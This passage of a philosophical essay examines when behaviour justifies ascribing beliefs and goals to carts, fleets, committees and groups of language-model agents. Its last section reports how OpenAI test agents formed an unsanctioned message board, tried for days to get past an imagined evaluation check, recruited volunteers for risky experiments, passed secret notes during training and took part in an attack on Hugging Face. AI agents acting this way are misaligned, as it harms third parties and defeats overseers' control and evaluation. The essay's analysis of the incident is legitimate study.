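Beliefs are just as hard to infer from behavior. In an example adapted from a task described by McGregor and colleagues, a cart must deliver one parcel. It puts the parcel on a chute that works nine times out of ten, but it can't see whether the parcel has gone through. A green button sends a second parcel if the first has arrived, and a red button clears a jam. The cart should always press red, because if the parcel has arrived, its task is already done. An observer who sees the cart press red can't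 tell from that alone whether it believes the chute is jammed, or thinks a jam is unlikely but knows that its choice matters only if there is one.

These results show that we can't sort all systems into agents and non-agents by their behaviour alone. They matter much less for the narrower question of whether a particular goal account predicts better than a particular rival. For example, a goal could be to "make exactly these ten moves". With four directions, there are $4^{10}$ such goals, or about a million. If they share their prior weight equally, each starts with about one millionth of it, and the observer has to watch the whole route to find out which one applies. Such a goal predicts no more than a list of the moves would. McCarthy's preference for ascribing fewer beliefs would also exclude it.

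McGregor and colleagues agree that explanations of this kind would rarely be fruitful. Their framework can't yet be used to judge which attributions are better or more natural, which they call a crucial gap, and they suspect that the answer lies in the limited memory and computing power of real systems. The framework also covers only behaviour and doesn't distinguish believing that a jar holds seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. They suggest that an account of delays and errors would need some notion of how the system processes information. Such an account might eventually help with the cart, because hesitating for longer when the detour was more complicated would be some evidence of planning, even if every move were the same as before. They leave systems that interact with each other, like the two carts, to future work.

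### Success so far and success in new conditions

Suppose the observer has a sensible goal account that has predicted the cart's moves well for a month. One could still ask what justifies relying on it when something new happens. This objection came up on the forum LessWrong in response to *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021). The post recommends that people stop debating whether future AI systems will "be agents" and instead debate how much sense it makes to consider a particular system an agent, given the information available.

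The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah mostly agreed, but thought this wasn't enough for arguments about the risks of AI. Those arguments predict that a system will do something it has never done before, with catastrophic results. If calling the system an agent means only that the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, then its past behaviour supports the label only in the circumstances already observed. Shah said that extending the prediction to new circumstances requires other information, such as details of the mechanism, trends in the data, or knowledge of what kinds of solution the training tends to produce.

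jbkjr replied that one can require an intentional model to work in new conditions as well. But to build such a model, one would want it to mirror the causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, which requires further assumptions about how the system is built. The intentional stance would still say what people mean by "agent", and the further assumptions would explain why the predictions carry over. Shah agreed with all of this.

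The cart example supports him. The cart's goal could be "reach the station" or "reach the station without entering the area where people work". If no route so far has come near that area, both goals have given every observed move the same probability. Watching the cart has therefore not changed the odds between them, and another thousand ordinary trips won't either. The difference matters when the only way around a crate goes through the area. An engineer who knows that the cart searches for the shortest route on a map, and that nobody has marked the area on the map, can predict that the cart will drive through it.

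Mechanical models can fail in new conditions too. The fixed-route model did slightly better than the goal model until the crate fell. Knowing the mechanism helps only if the observer knows the parts that matter in the new situation.

Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance*, argue that the intentional stance is particularly useful for events nobody has seen before. They imagine an automated attendant at a petrol station that has seen a stranger approach a customer to ask for directions and a customer run from a burning car. It then sees a stranger approach a customer, who runs away. By combining the two earlier cases, the attendant can infer that the customer felt threatened and call for help, even if it has no knowledge of carjacking.

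Their program first tried to recognise simulated behaviour by comparing sequences of events, but this could be ambiguous. In one comparison, the sequences for chopping wood and for responding to the weather matched perfectly. They therefore had the program look for analogies between reasons. For example, it could relate going to bed when tired to going to a fire when cold, because in both cases an object satisfies an unmet desire.

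This answers part of Shah's objection, since a reason learned in one situation can apply in another that looks different. But the program relied on a library of past experiences for which it already had the reasons. The inference at the petrol station also works because the customer is a person, and people who run from fires generally run from attackers too. For a machine, we would first have to find out whether the mechanism that makes it avoid fires also makes it avoid other dangers, which again raises the question of how it is built.

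### What people find satisfying

So far we have judged accounts by how well they predict. People also judge explanations by whether they find them satisfying, and designers of self-driving cars have to explain the cars to passengers. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied what kinds of explanation people give and prefer.

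The researchers made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, each with one blue car. In one, the car slows before a corner where a building blocks its view, turns right and then stops for pedestrians. In the first study, 54 people each watched seven animations. For each animation, they described what the car did, explained why it took these actions rather than others to reach its goal (purpose), explained how the situation influenced it (mechanism), and described changes that would have made it act differently (counterfactuals). Half of the participants read that the car was self-driving.

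This produced 986 usable explanations, not counting the plain descriptions. In the second study, 382 other people each rated 13 explanations of one animation on five-point scales. The researchers averaged the ratings for sufficient detail, completeness and satisfaction into a single quality score.

Answers to the purpose and mechanism questions scored almost the same. Both scored slightly higher than answers to the counterfactual questions, by an estimated 0.09 for purpose and 0.10 for mechanism. For the car at the corner, one highly rated answer said that the car acted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe (4.8 out of 5). Another said that the pedestrians and the sharp turn had influenced it (4.78). Short answers of either kind, such as "It just followed the directions" (2.06), scored poorly.

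The raters also judged how much each explanation was about the car's goals, desires or intentions. This judgement predicted quality better than anything else they rated, including how much an explanation dealt with other road users or with the road layout and traffic laws. It was also the best predictor of whether an explanation helped them judge when to trust the car. Whether an explanation's writer had believed that the car was self-driving made no detectable difference to quality.

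So people readily explain a car's behavior by its goals, and they like explanations that mention those goals. But the study doesn't show that they prefer intentional explanations to mechanistic ones. Answers to the two questions received similar scores, and 73 percent of all the explanations mixed at least two kinds. Gyevnar and colleagues also count references to function as purpose, so their purpose category combines Dennett's design and intentional stances. Participants had no information about the car's software, so they answered the mechanism question by citing pedestrians and road markings. And because the same people rated goals and quality together, those who liked an explanation may have rated it higher on everything.

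As Gyevnar and colleagues point out, the ratings also don't show whether a satisfying explanation helps people predict what the car will do next. Earlier experiments they cite give reason to doubt that it does. People in those experiments saw the decisions of very simple algorithms, such as one that judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. Counterfactual explanations, which did worst in the traffic study, satisfied people more than mechanistic ones and helped them predict the system better.

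In *What did my car say* (2025), 232 people took a simulated ride in an autonomous car that explained its decisions, sometimes wrongly. Errors in the explanations lowered people's ratings of the car's driving ability, even though it drove the same way whether its explanations were right or wrong.

To test which explanations help people predict behaviour, an experiment could give groups different explanations and ask them what will happen in a new situation. Suppose a car has stopped at several crossings. One group learns that it stops to let people cross safely, and another that it stops whenever its camera detects the outline of a person near the road. Both groups will correctly predict what the car does at the next ordinary crossing. If the car then approaches a bus shelter with a life-size poster of a woman on it, the first group will expect it to drive on and the second will expect it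 to brake.

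## Groups described as a single agent

A *group agent* is a group that people describe as a single agent with its own beliefs and goals. For example, an observer can treat the two carts in the corridor as one agent with two bodies, and predict what they will do without considering what each cart expects of the other. An agent that wanted to get both bodies past the crate would send them down different aisles. But if the carts choose their aisles independently and at random, they will pick the same one half the time, and the prediction will be wrong. Describing a group as a single agent is therefore a claim about how its members work together, and evidence can count against it.

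### A map that no vehicle makes alone

Some of the researchers behind the Idaho fleet wanted to describe the fleet itself as an agent. In *The ontological status of autonomous underwater vehicle fleets*, Ray, O'Rourke and Edwards (2009) compare it to an ant colony, which people generally think of as a single entity. Only the colony as a whole can relocate or nurture its queen. They argue that such behaviour emerges at the level of the group and that a model has to describe it at that level, so designers should plan a mission at both the vehicle and fleet levels.

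Their companion paper, *Using collective intentionality to model fleets of autonomous underwater vehicles* (2009), describes fleets in psychological terms. A group has "collective intentionality" if it pursues a goal as a group and uses states that are spread among its members and jointly directed at the goal. Their example is searching an area and mapping it. The vehicles can produce the map only by cooperating and exchanging information, so Ray and colleagues count the mapping as something the fleet does, in addition to what the individual vehicles do. They expect modelling a fleet this way to make its organisation more flexible, its coordination more effective and its knowledge sharing more efficient.

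"No vehicle could make the map alone" can mean that one vehicle lacks the time or range, just as one person can't carry a piano, or that a complete account of the vehicles and their messages would fail to explain the map. Only the second meaning would show that the fleet needs a description of its own, and the map gives no reason to believe it. Every entry starts with one vehicle's sonar reading, which is sent in a message and then used to update a cell according to a rule. The ant colony doesn't show the need for a group description either, since trail-laying rules explain how a colony comes to prefer a branch that no single ant has compared with the other.

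Describing the fleet as one agent can also hide differences between the vehicles that explain its behavior. In the example of the lost report, vehicle 2 had recorded an object on its map and vehicle 3 had not. Saying that the fleet believed there was an object makes its failure to send the closest vehicle puzzling, while saying that it didn't makes vehicle 2's second broadcast puzzling. The separate maps explain both. Whether the fleet "believes" there is an object has a clear answer only once something combines the maps, such as a program on the support ship that merges them after the mission, and the answer depends on the rule for combining them. The merged map shows the object if the program marks a cell when any vehicle has reported an object there, but not if it requires all the maps to agree.

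### Whether part of a believer can believe

Horn and colleagues consider an objection to treating both the fleet and its individual vehicles as believers. A person can believe that Stevie Wonder is a great musician, but her left hand can't, and even "her brain believes it" sounds wrong. So it seems that the parts of an intentional system are not themselves intentional. If so, we have to choose between attributing beliefs to the fleet and attributing them to the vehicles that are part of it.

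Horn and colleagues reject the premise about parts. Even if none of our own parts believed anything, that could be an accident of how humans are built and would prove nothing about fleets. They also think that one of our parts, the immune system, does have beliefs. It represents the objects it meets in the body, acts on that information, and works towards restoring health. It can increase blood flow to someone's leg without their knowledge, and it seems more natural to credit the immune system with this than the person.

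The immune system is a weaker example than it looks, because biologists can explain an immune response by describing which molecules bind to which cells and what each type of cell does next. Someone who doubts that thermostats have beliefs will, for the same reason, doubt that the immune system has them.

Their other example is human groups. Football teams try to counter a blitz, orchestras accompany soloists, and nations invade one another. The players and musicians have beliefs of their own. This is a good reply to the objection, because the objection assumes that a fleet can be intentional. Anyone who accepts that a fleet of small submarines can be intentional can hardly deny that an orchestra can be, so at least some intentional systems have intentional parts.

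But the reply doesn't show that fleets or orchestras *are* intentional. Horn and colleagues add that a group's state of mind supervenes on its members' states of mind, meaning that the members' states determine the group's without being identical to it. If so, someone who knew everything about the members could in principle work out the group's state of mind. A defender of group agents still has to show what an account of the members alone would miss.

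### Three judges and a contract

The best-known attempt to show this concerns committees. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, take an example from two scholars of law and economics in which a three-judge court must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

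| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority views contradict each other. Two of the three judges find a valid contract, two find a breach, and two find that the defendant isn't liable. If the court votes only on the conclusion, the defendant isn't liable. If it votes on the two premises and applies the law to the results, the defendant is liable, although most of the judges think otherwise.

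In a more extreme example of theirs, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would be effective and the loss of pay would be bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice even though every premise has a two-to-one majority. If the group reasons from its majority views on the premises, it will adopt a policy that no member supports.

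It might seem that a cleverer way of counting votes would avoid the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure sufficiently like majority voting can do so, and the three judges are enough to see why. Write $P$ for "there was a valid contract" and $Q$ for "there was a breach". Suppose that the procedure counts all judges equally, applies the same rule to every proposition, and accepts exactly one of each proposition and its negation. In the table, three propositions have exactly two votes each:

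$$P,\qquad Q,\qquad \neg(P\wedge Q)$$

The procedure must therefore treat the three propositions alike. If it accepts all three, the court holds that there was a contract and a breach, but not both. If it rejects all three, the court accepts their opposites and holds that there was no contract and no breach, but that there were both. Either way, the court contradicts itself. To guarantee consistency, it must treat some propositions differently from others, for example by never voting on the conclusion.

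Pettit (2003) points out in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that a group could also keep its vote on the conclusion and overrule the majority on one of the premises. Or it could require unanimity, but then it would often reach no decision. A group that votes on one question at a time can still contradict itself. List and Pettit imagine a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it takes another majority vote, it may contradict its earlier promises.

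Pettit uses the term "collectivizing reason" for applying the demands of consistency to the group's views and not just to each member's. He argues that groups that do this are intentional subjects in their own right and can think very differently from their members. He does not think they have a collective consciousness.

If the workers adopt the pay sacrifice on the basis of their premises, their case does rule out the simple view that a group believes whatever most of its members believe. That view would be the simplest version of the "summative" accounts described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, on which a statement about a group's belief is true because its members have certain states of mind.

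### What the committee leaves to explain

The claim that explaining such a group requires a description in terms of beliefs and goals needs a separate argument. The court's verdict follows from six votes on the premises and one rule, "find the defendant liable if both premises have a majority". The same pattern could arise in a fleet of three underwater vehicles that should call for a diver if and only if an object is both metallic and new since the last survey. Suppose vehicle 1 classifies the object as metallic but not new, vehicle 2 as new but not metallic, and vehicle 3 as both. A simple circuit that takes a majority on each property and then combines the two results will call for a diver. Two of the three vehicles would not have done so, and the circuit explains the difference.

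The party is a better case for group beliefs. Suppose a journalist knows about the promises of January and June, and knows that the party refuses to borrow. If the party keeps its positions consistent, she can predict in August that it will cut other spending. She doesn't need to know how any member will vote, or whether the party stays consistent through its voting rules, a strict chairperson or a long private argument. As with Dennett's stockbroker, many different sequences of events would lead to the same result.

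A functional account can also describe the pattern, with the rule "check each new decision against the record and reject it if it conflicts". But to use the rule, the journalist has to know what the recorded positions mean and what follows from them. Working that out is almost the same as asking what the party believes and wants, so the two accounts differ much less here than they did for the warehouse lock.

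The group-level prediction can also fail because members have aims of their own. Suppose judge 1 cares mainly about the verdict and knows that the court will vote only on the premises. He thinks the contract was valid, but by voting that it was not, he can turn a two-to-one majority for that premise into a two-to-one majority against it, so that the defendant is found not liable. Describing the court as a single reasoner captures its finding that there was no valid contract but does not explain it, because the explanation depends on what one judge wanted and what he knew about the procedure.

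*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the committee argument empirically. Sometimes a court states premises that only a minority of its judges support. If these premises carry as much weight in later cases as those a majority supports, that would suggest the court has a mind of its own. If they carry less, the court's position looks reducible to the judges' positions. The test found no discontinuity between the group's attitudes and its members', which is evidence against treating a court as a separate mind. A party or company that binds itself more firmly to its past positions might behave differently.

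### From a useful description to a real agent

List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that if a group cannot be explained without treating it as an agent, this is at least good evidence that it is one. He defines a system as having free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through its intentional states. To find out whether a system meets these conditions, he proposes asking whether the best explanation of it treats it as meeting them. He applies the same test to people, AI systems and organised groups such as companies.

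Dennett sometimes defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour can be successfully predicted from the intentional stance. List treats this predictive success as only an indicator of agency, just as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. He compares agency to gravity. The best explanation of what physicists observe assumes that gravity exists, and this is evidence that it does.

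List argues that a low-level description doesn't make a higher-level one false. Neurons fire when people vote, but we still explain the vote by what people want. This is his reply to a possible objection that talk of agency is a useful heuristic, while in reality there is only a mechanism. He adds a test for whether a higher-level state causes an action. The action must not occur without the state, and must still occur when the state is present in other similar circumstances. His intention to vote "yes" in a committee passes this test, because he would raise his arm in many slightly different states of his brain and body. One exact brain state fails it, because he would still raise his arm if that state were slightly different.

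The party can also pass this test. It would not cut other spending without its earlier promises, but given those promises it would make the cuts even if a few members changed their votes. The three-judge court does less well, because a single changed vote can reverse the verdict. In such a small group, one judge's views may explain the outcome better than anything about the court as a whole.

List would ascribe free will to a system only if it is clearly better explained as an agent that makes choices. He excludes a thermostat and, more surprisingly, a simple chess computer, which was Dennett's original example of an intentional system. The chess computer can be described as choosing the best move, but also as a device that goes from each position to exactly one next position. By this standard the Idaho fleet doesn't qualify either, at least in the lost report, because a few rules explain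 what the vehicles do. List thinks companies and other suitably organised groups do qualify, and notes that economists routinely model firms as rational agents that maximise profit.

An instrumentalist, who takes such descriptions to be only tools for prediction, can question the comparison with gravity. List says that if an AI system is so complex that explaining it in other terms is practically infeasible, we can treat it as we treat people. But what is infeasible depends on who is explaining. Engineers model the water in a pipe as a continuous fluid because it is practical, without concluding that water has no gaps between its molecules. Similarly, economists may have to model a firm as a single profit-maximiser because they can't follow ten thousand employees, but this need comes from the economists' limits and doesn't show that the firm itself has a goal.

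List could answer that the fluid model does reveal something real. Water's pressure and viscosity explain how it behaves, even though no single molecule has either. That is a fair answer, but it supports only a limited conclusion. If a party's commitments reliably make a difference to its decisions, then it has commitments in whatever sense the explanation requires, but it may not resemble a person in other respects. List holds that a system could have free will without being conscious, and that moral responsibility requires more than free will.

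### Ten agents and a hidden number

Groups of language-model agents are difficult to judge by List's standard because nobody can directly inspect the rules their members follow. But researchers can still measure from outside whether the members' behaviour is coordinated. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) did this with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents.

The agents played a guessing game that psychologists had earlier tried with people. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't send messages, see one another's guesses or know the group's size. After each round, they all learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

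Suppose the target is 123 and all ten agents use the same strategy of halving the remaining range. They soon find that the total is too low (120) when they all guess 12 and too high (130) when they all guess 13. If they keep moving together, they will alternate between the two forever. They can win if three of them guess 13 and the other seven guess 12, so they have to behave differently without any way to agree on who does what.

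Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the *plain* condition, the agents received only the rules and the advice to halve the range. In the *persona* condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. In what Riedl calls the *theory-of-mind* condition, the agents had personas and were also told to think through what the others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing, and adapt their own guess to complement the group.

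#### Synergy in a staircase lamp

Riedl measured *synergy* to find out whether a group was more than a collection of individuals. Synergy is information that several things provide together but none provides alone. For example, many staircases have a lamp that can be turned on or off by a switch upstairs or another downstairs. You need to know the positions of both switches to tell whether the lamp is on.

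| Upstairs switch | Downstairs switch | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Off |
| 0 | 1 | On |
| 1 | 0 | On |
| 1 | 1 | Off |

Logicians call this rule "exclusive or", because the lamp is on when exactly one switch is at 1. Suppose each switch is equally likely to be in either position, whatever the position of the other. Someone who sees only one switch learns nothing about the lamp, which is still as likely to be on as off, but someone who sees both knows whether it is on. One bit is the information that settles a question with two equally likely answers, so each switch alone provides 0 bits about the lamp and the pair provides 1 bit, all of which is synergy.

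The opposite is *redundancy*. If a rod linked the switches so that they always moved together, and the lamp were on whenever they were at 1, either switch would provide the full bit and the other would add nothing.

One of Riedl's measures extends this comparison to a group over time. Let $V_t$ be the amount by which the group misses its target in round $t$, let $X_{k,t}$ be agent $k$'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and let $I(\cdot\,;\cdot)$ be the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. Then

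$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

If $S$ is positive, the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each guess provides separately. Redundancy lowers $S$, because the sum counts information the guesses share more than once.

Two other measures apply to smaller sets of agents. The first is the synergy between two agents' current guesses in predicting the pair's next guesses. The second, $I_3$, is the information that three agents' guesses jointly provide about the group's next error. Riedl compares $I_3$ with the information from the best pair among the three to see whether the third agent adds any. A high $I_3$ doesn't itself indicate synergy, since it can also be high when all three agents provide the same information.

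#### What the groups did

| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Joint information from three agents ($I_3$), compared with shuffled data | About zero | About zero | Clearly positive |
| Information that the third agent adds to the best pair | Slightly positive | About zero | About zero |

Only groups in the theory-of-mind condition showed stable alignment, meaning that a few agents' guesses reliably indicated where the whole group was heading. Agents in these groups also differed from one another more consistently, with some tending to guess higher and others lower. Riedl concludes that the right prompt can turn an aggregate of agents into an integrated collective.

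All three conditions showed some synergy, but how much depended on the test. When Riedl applied the measure $S$ to single groups, about 3.5 percent passed at the usual threshold, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance. The evidence comes from combining the groups, which gave significant results in every condition. Only the theory-of-mind condition passed a stricter version of the pair test, which sorted the guesses into three levels and subtracted what uncoordinated agents would do.

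The conditions therefore differ most clearly in alignment, not in synergy. In the groups that looked most like a unit, a third agent added nothing to what the best pair already showed. Riedl's explanation is that the agents can't observe one another, so each adjusts to the same group feedback.

The aligned groups also did not win significantly more often. Riedl did find that, in the first ten rounds, groups with more of both synergy and redundancy did better, although neither predicted success by itself. The instruction to think about others may have helped a little by increasing synergy, though the estimate fell just short of statistical significance.

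Riedl warns against reading synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition or consciousness. Synergy is a property of how parts relate to a whole, and such structures also arise among simple learning programs and in the spread of contagion. The staircase lamp has as much synergy as two switches can have, yet an electrician can explain it completely.

The experiment also doesn't compare a description of the group as an agent with a functional one. Riedl's baselines are groups whose members don't coordinate, so beating them shows that the members' guesses fit together. Forcing one agent to guess 50 in every round, to see whether the others compensate, wouldn't test for a group goal. The others would get the feedback "too high" more often, and the rule "guess lower after 'too high'" would be enough to make them compensate. Besides, the agents in the third condition complemented one another after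 reading an instruction to do so, which explains much of their behavior without reference to a group goal.

#### When thinking about others gets in the way

Riedl repeated the game with four other models, running 100 groups per condition. Groups of the small model Llama 3.1 8B won 11 percent of their games in the plain condition, 14 percent with personas, and 5.5 percent with personas and an instruction to think about others. For Gemini 2.0 Flash the figures were 60, 75 and 71 percent.

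Qwen3 reasons at length before it answers, and it often failed to stop reasoning. An agent that had heard "too low" after guessing 8 and "too high" after guessing 9 would look for a whole number in between and reread the instructions, without accounting for the other agents' changed guesses. Other agents did account for them and tried to work out what the rest would do, but couldn't because they had no information about them. Some assumed that everyone else would repeat their last guess. A similar regress arose with the carts in the corridor. Riedl made the agents more reliable by adding one line to the prompt, which told them to repeat their last guess if they found themselves reconsidering it more than once.

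### Belief modules that can be switched off

Riedl varied a sentence or two in a prompt. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) gave language-model agents separate sections for their own beliefs and for their expectations about others, and compared teams with and without these sections. This is close to the test of removing a feature to see what changes.

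Three agents supply a simulated city, one with food, one with medicine and one with security. The city has a depot and three ordinary districts, the furthest of which is two moves from the depot. Each district uses 10 units of each resource every turn. Its health starts at 100 and falls by 5 points a turn when supplies drop below 20 units, and by 10 points when they drop below 10. An agent can move to a neighbouring district or unload what it carries. The agents take turns, and they write messages to a shared memory because they depend on one another for news of districts they can't see. Each agent gets seven turns, and the team's score is the average health of the three districts at the end.

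In the "beliefs on others" section, an agent writes what it expects its teammates to do. In the "internal beliefs" section, it describes the state of the game as it understands it. The system translates the second section into logical statements, and a program called Clingo checks them for contradictions. If Clingo finds any, the agent receives an explanation and has up to three attempts to revise its beliefs. Kostka and Chudziak tested teams with neither section, with one and with both.

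The results varied by model. Teams running GPT-4o did well in every version, including the one with neither section. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo improved when given both sections. Llama 3.1 8B did best with only the section about others and got worse when its own beliefs were added. Weaker models often predicted their teammates wrongly and coordinated badly as a result. Kostka and Chudziak didn't test for statistical significance, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. But the study shows that an explicit record of beliefs isn't necessary for good teamwork on this task and doesn't guarantee it.

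Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, and thinking about others seemed to help it in the city but hurt it in the guessing game. This may be because the supply agents can base predictions on one another's roles and messages, while the agents in the guessing game have only the feedback "too high" or "too low".

The consistency check resembles what Pettit asks of a group, but it applies to one agent at a time. The food agent and the medicine agent must each have consistent beliefs, though they may disagree about how much food is left in a district that only one of them has visited. The team has a common score and message store, but it has no procedure like the court's premise-based vote to combine the agents' private beliefs into a single view.

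The section about others covers the teammates' likely plans and actions. An agent could often fill it in from their roles, using rules such as "the food agent will go where food is lowest", so the section may not concern beliefs at all, despite its name. A useful further experiment would replace it with a short table of such rules. If the teams did just as well, the benefit would come from predicting what teammates do, whether or not any agent represents what they believe.

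## Language-model agents on shared message boards

Researchers gave the supply agents a shared message store. In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing set up a message board by themselves, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed how the agents used the board. Two of the investigators work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The OpenAI agents went beyond the limits of their tasks, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

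The board is harder to explain than the earlier cases because nobody wrote rules for it, and the agents made up their own conventions within a few days. The Idaho vehicles had a message format, and Tambe's pilots had a list of conditions for ending a task, so an engineer could compare those rules with an account in terms of beliefs and goals.

### A thousand agents and a coordinator

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of computer security tasks. The people who devised the tasks estimate that 30 to 40 percent of them can't be solved in the intended way. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these posted a message asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of about 60 each.

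The investigators sorted most of the messages by type. Not counting files and messages they couldn't classify, about 53 percent of the messages shared information or ideas and 27 percent asked for something. Only about 5 percent explicitly coordinated work, for example by claiming a job or telling others to stop.

The most important coordinator joined about ten hours after the first message. It had the same task as the agent that had opened the board but a much larger budget, so the first agent handed over its notes. While the coordinator was active, it sent about 10 percent of all assignments. Other agents sent the rest, so the board had no single chain of command. Agents that received its assignments often passed on parts of the work, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to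 50 percent. Many assignments named only something to find out, so they were cases of goal delegation.

The agents also developed conventions for managing what they shared. They wrote "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone and "VETO" to block a proposed action, and they called the agent responsible for a piece of work its "owner". In one case, only the owner had permission to write a file. The file disappeared and the owner didn't answer. A teammate with a copy looked up how another agent had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody vetoed. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

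HOLD does the same job as the lock in the warehouse, and a functional account explains the purpose of both equally well. But an agent could ignore a hold, while the warehouse robot could not ignore the lock. One agent noted that many others were violating a hold and decided to keep respecting it. A functional account can't predict which agents will follow the convention.

### A check that did not exist

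Within hours of the first message, the agents had an answer to their tasks that would have earned full marks, but they kept working. They had read a paper about the test and concluded that they had to pass two checks, one on the answer and one on how they had obtained it. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past the second check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI used only the first.

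Someone who knew exactly how the scoring worked, but not what the agents had read, would have expected them to hand in the answer and stop. Their behaviour makes sense only if they believed there was a second check. Dennett's rule is that anyone who attributes a false belief to a system must explain how the system came to hold it. That condition is met here, because the agents got this belief from their reading of the paper.

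In the warehouse, a 1 in a memory cell explained B's wait just as well as a false belief did. The belief in a second check is harder to replace with a record like that because it affected many different actions. It led agents to start research projects and to warn newcomers not to look at the ready-made answer. Agents that had already seen the answer thought the second check would disqualify them, and called themselves "poisoned". A functional account would need a rule for each of these responses, and for others that nobody has seen yet. The easiest way to work out those rules is to ask what an agent would do if it wanted to pass and believed there was a second check.

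The first agent told the coordinator that the scorer was strict, and the coordinator acted on that message. A defender of functional explanation could reply that this message was a record after all. An explanation based on the message is a better rival to one based on beliefs and goals than a description of the scoring software is, because it includes what the agents had read. But the message had these effects only because the coordinator could work out what followed from it. An account that doesn't explain how the coordinator did this depends on what Dennett called a loan of intelligence.

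The belief survived partly because the agents had almost no way to test it. An agent stopped running once it handed in its work, so it couldn't normally report back whether it had passed. On questions where the agents did get evidence, they changed their minds. Their working environments sometimes restarted without warning, and at first some agents blamed a shortage of memory. That explanation lost support after others reported restarts with plenty of memory free. One agent forecast when the next wave of restarts would come, and others rejected its theory after the forecast failed. The agents' beliefs about restarts therefore met McCarthy's requirement that beliefs change sensibly in response to observations and communications.

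### What the volunteers thought they had to lose

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own task and would help only other agents. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take part. In one early case, an agent encouraged a volunteer to try to trigger a restart. The volunteer never reported back, and within about ten minutes others were warning everyone not to repeat the attempt.

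This looks like devotion to the group, but an agent that thought it had already failed needed very little concern for others to volunteer. Let $p$ be the chance the agent thinks it still has of passing, and $r$ the risk that the experiment destroys that chance. Let $G$ be the number of other agents it expects to help, and $w$ the weight it gives to another agent's success compared with its own. Volunteering is then worthwhile if

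$$wG > rp$$

Suppose an experiment is certain to ruin the volunteer's task, so $r=1$, and has a one in ten chance of helping 100 others, so $G=10$. If the agent cares about another's success a hundredth as much as its own, the benefit is 0.1. It will volunteer if it thinks it is disqualified and puts its own chance of success at 0.02, but not if it puts that chance at 0.5.

The agents' written reasoning sometimes followed this pattern. One agent with a very large remaining budget at first worried about giving up its chance, but agreed to an experiment after reasoning that "our own utility maybe already near zero". Another agent had proposed a kind of risky experiment and prepared to run one, but then cancelled. It estimated that the experiment had a less than 5 percent chance of helping and that the risk to its own task was perhaps over 20 percent. So a mistake about the second check may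 explain some of the sacrifices as well as the research projects.

Obedience could also explain some of them. Language models learn to follow instructions, and the investigators note that agents may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. One volunteer reasoned that it should obey the collective. Because recruiters looked for agents with little to lose, the record doesn't show whether agents with good prospects would have agreed to the same requests. Testing this would require sending identical requests to agents with different prospects.

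Agents seemed to join the board's largest project more often out of interest in the scorer than to help others. The investigators had an AI program label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the project during its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as following a direct assignment or division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help peers or the collective. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

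### Copies of a model that continue a text

About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also attributes the incident mainly to the internal model. This suggests a rival explanation, in which the agents acted alike because of their shared training and did not need a shared goal.

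Training could have made the agents persistent and cooperative, so that they kept working together on whatever obstacle they met. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart, and another message board had appeared about five hours before the main one. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that agents were already leaving notes for one another during training in May, when researchers gave them tasks that should have been impossible. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists persistence as a valuable trait that can also amplify misaligned behaviour.

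Shared training explains well why so many agents kept going and helped each other. It explains less well why they worked on this particular obstacle when the answer they already had was enough. It also has to explain why copies of the same model acted so differently, with one handing out work and another cancelling its experiment. Pointing to their different situations still relies on the agents' false belief, because the situation that mattered included a check that existed only in what they had read and inferred.

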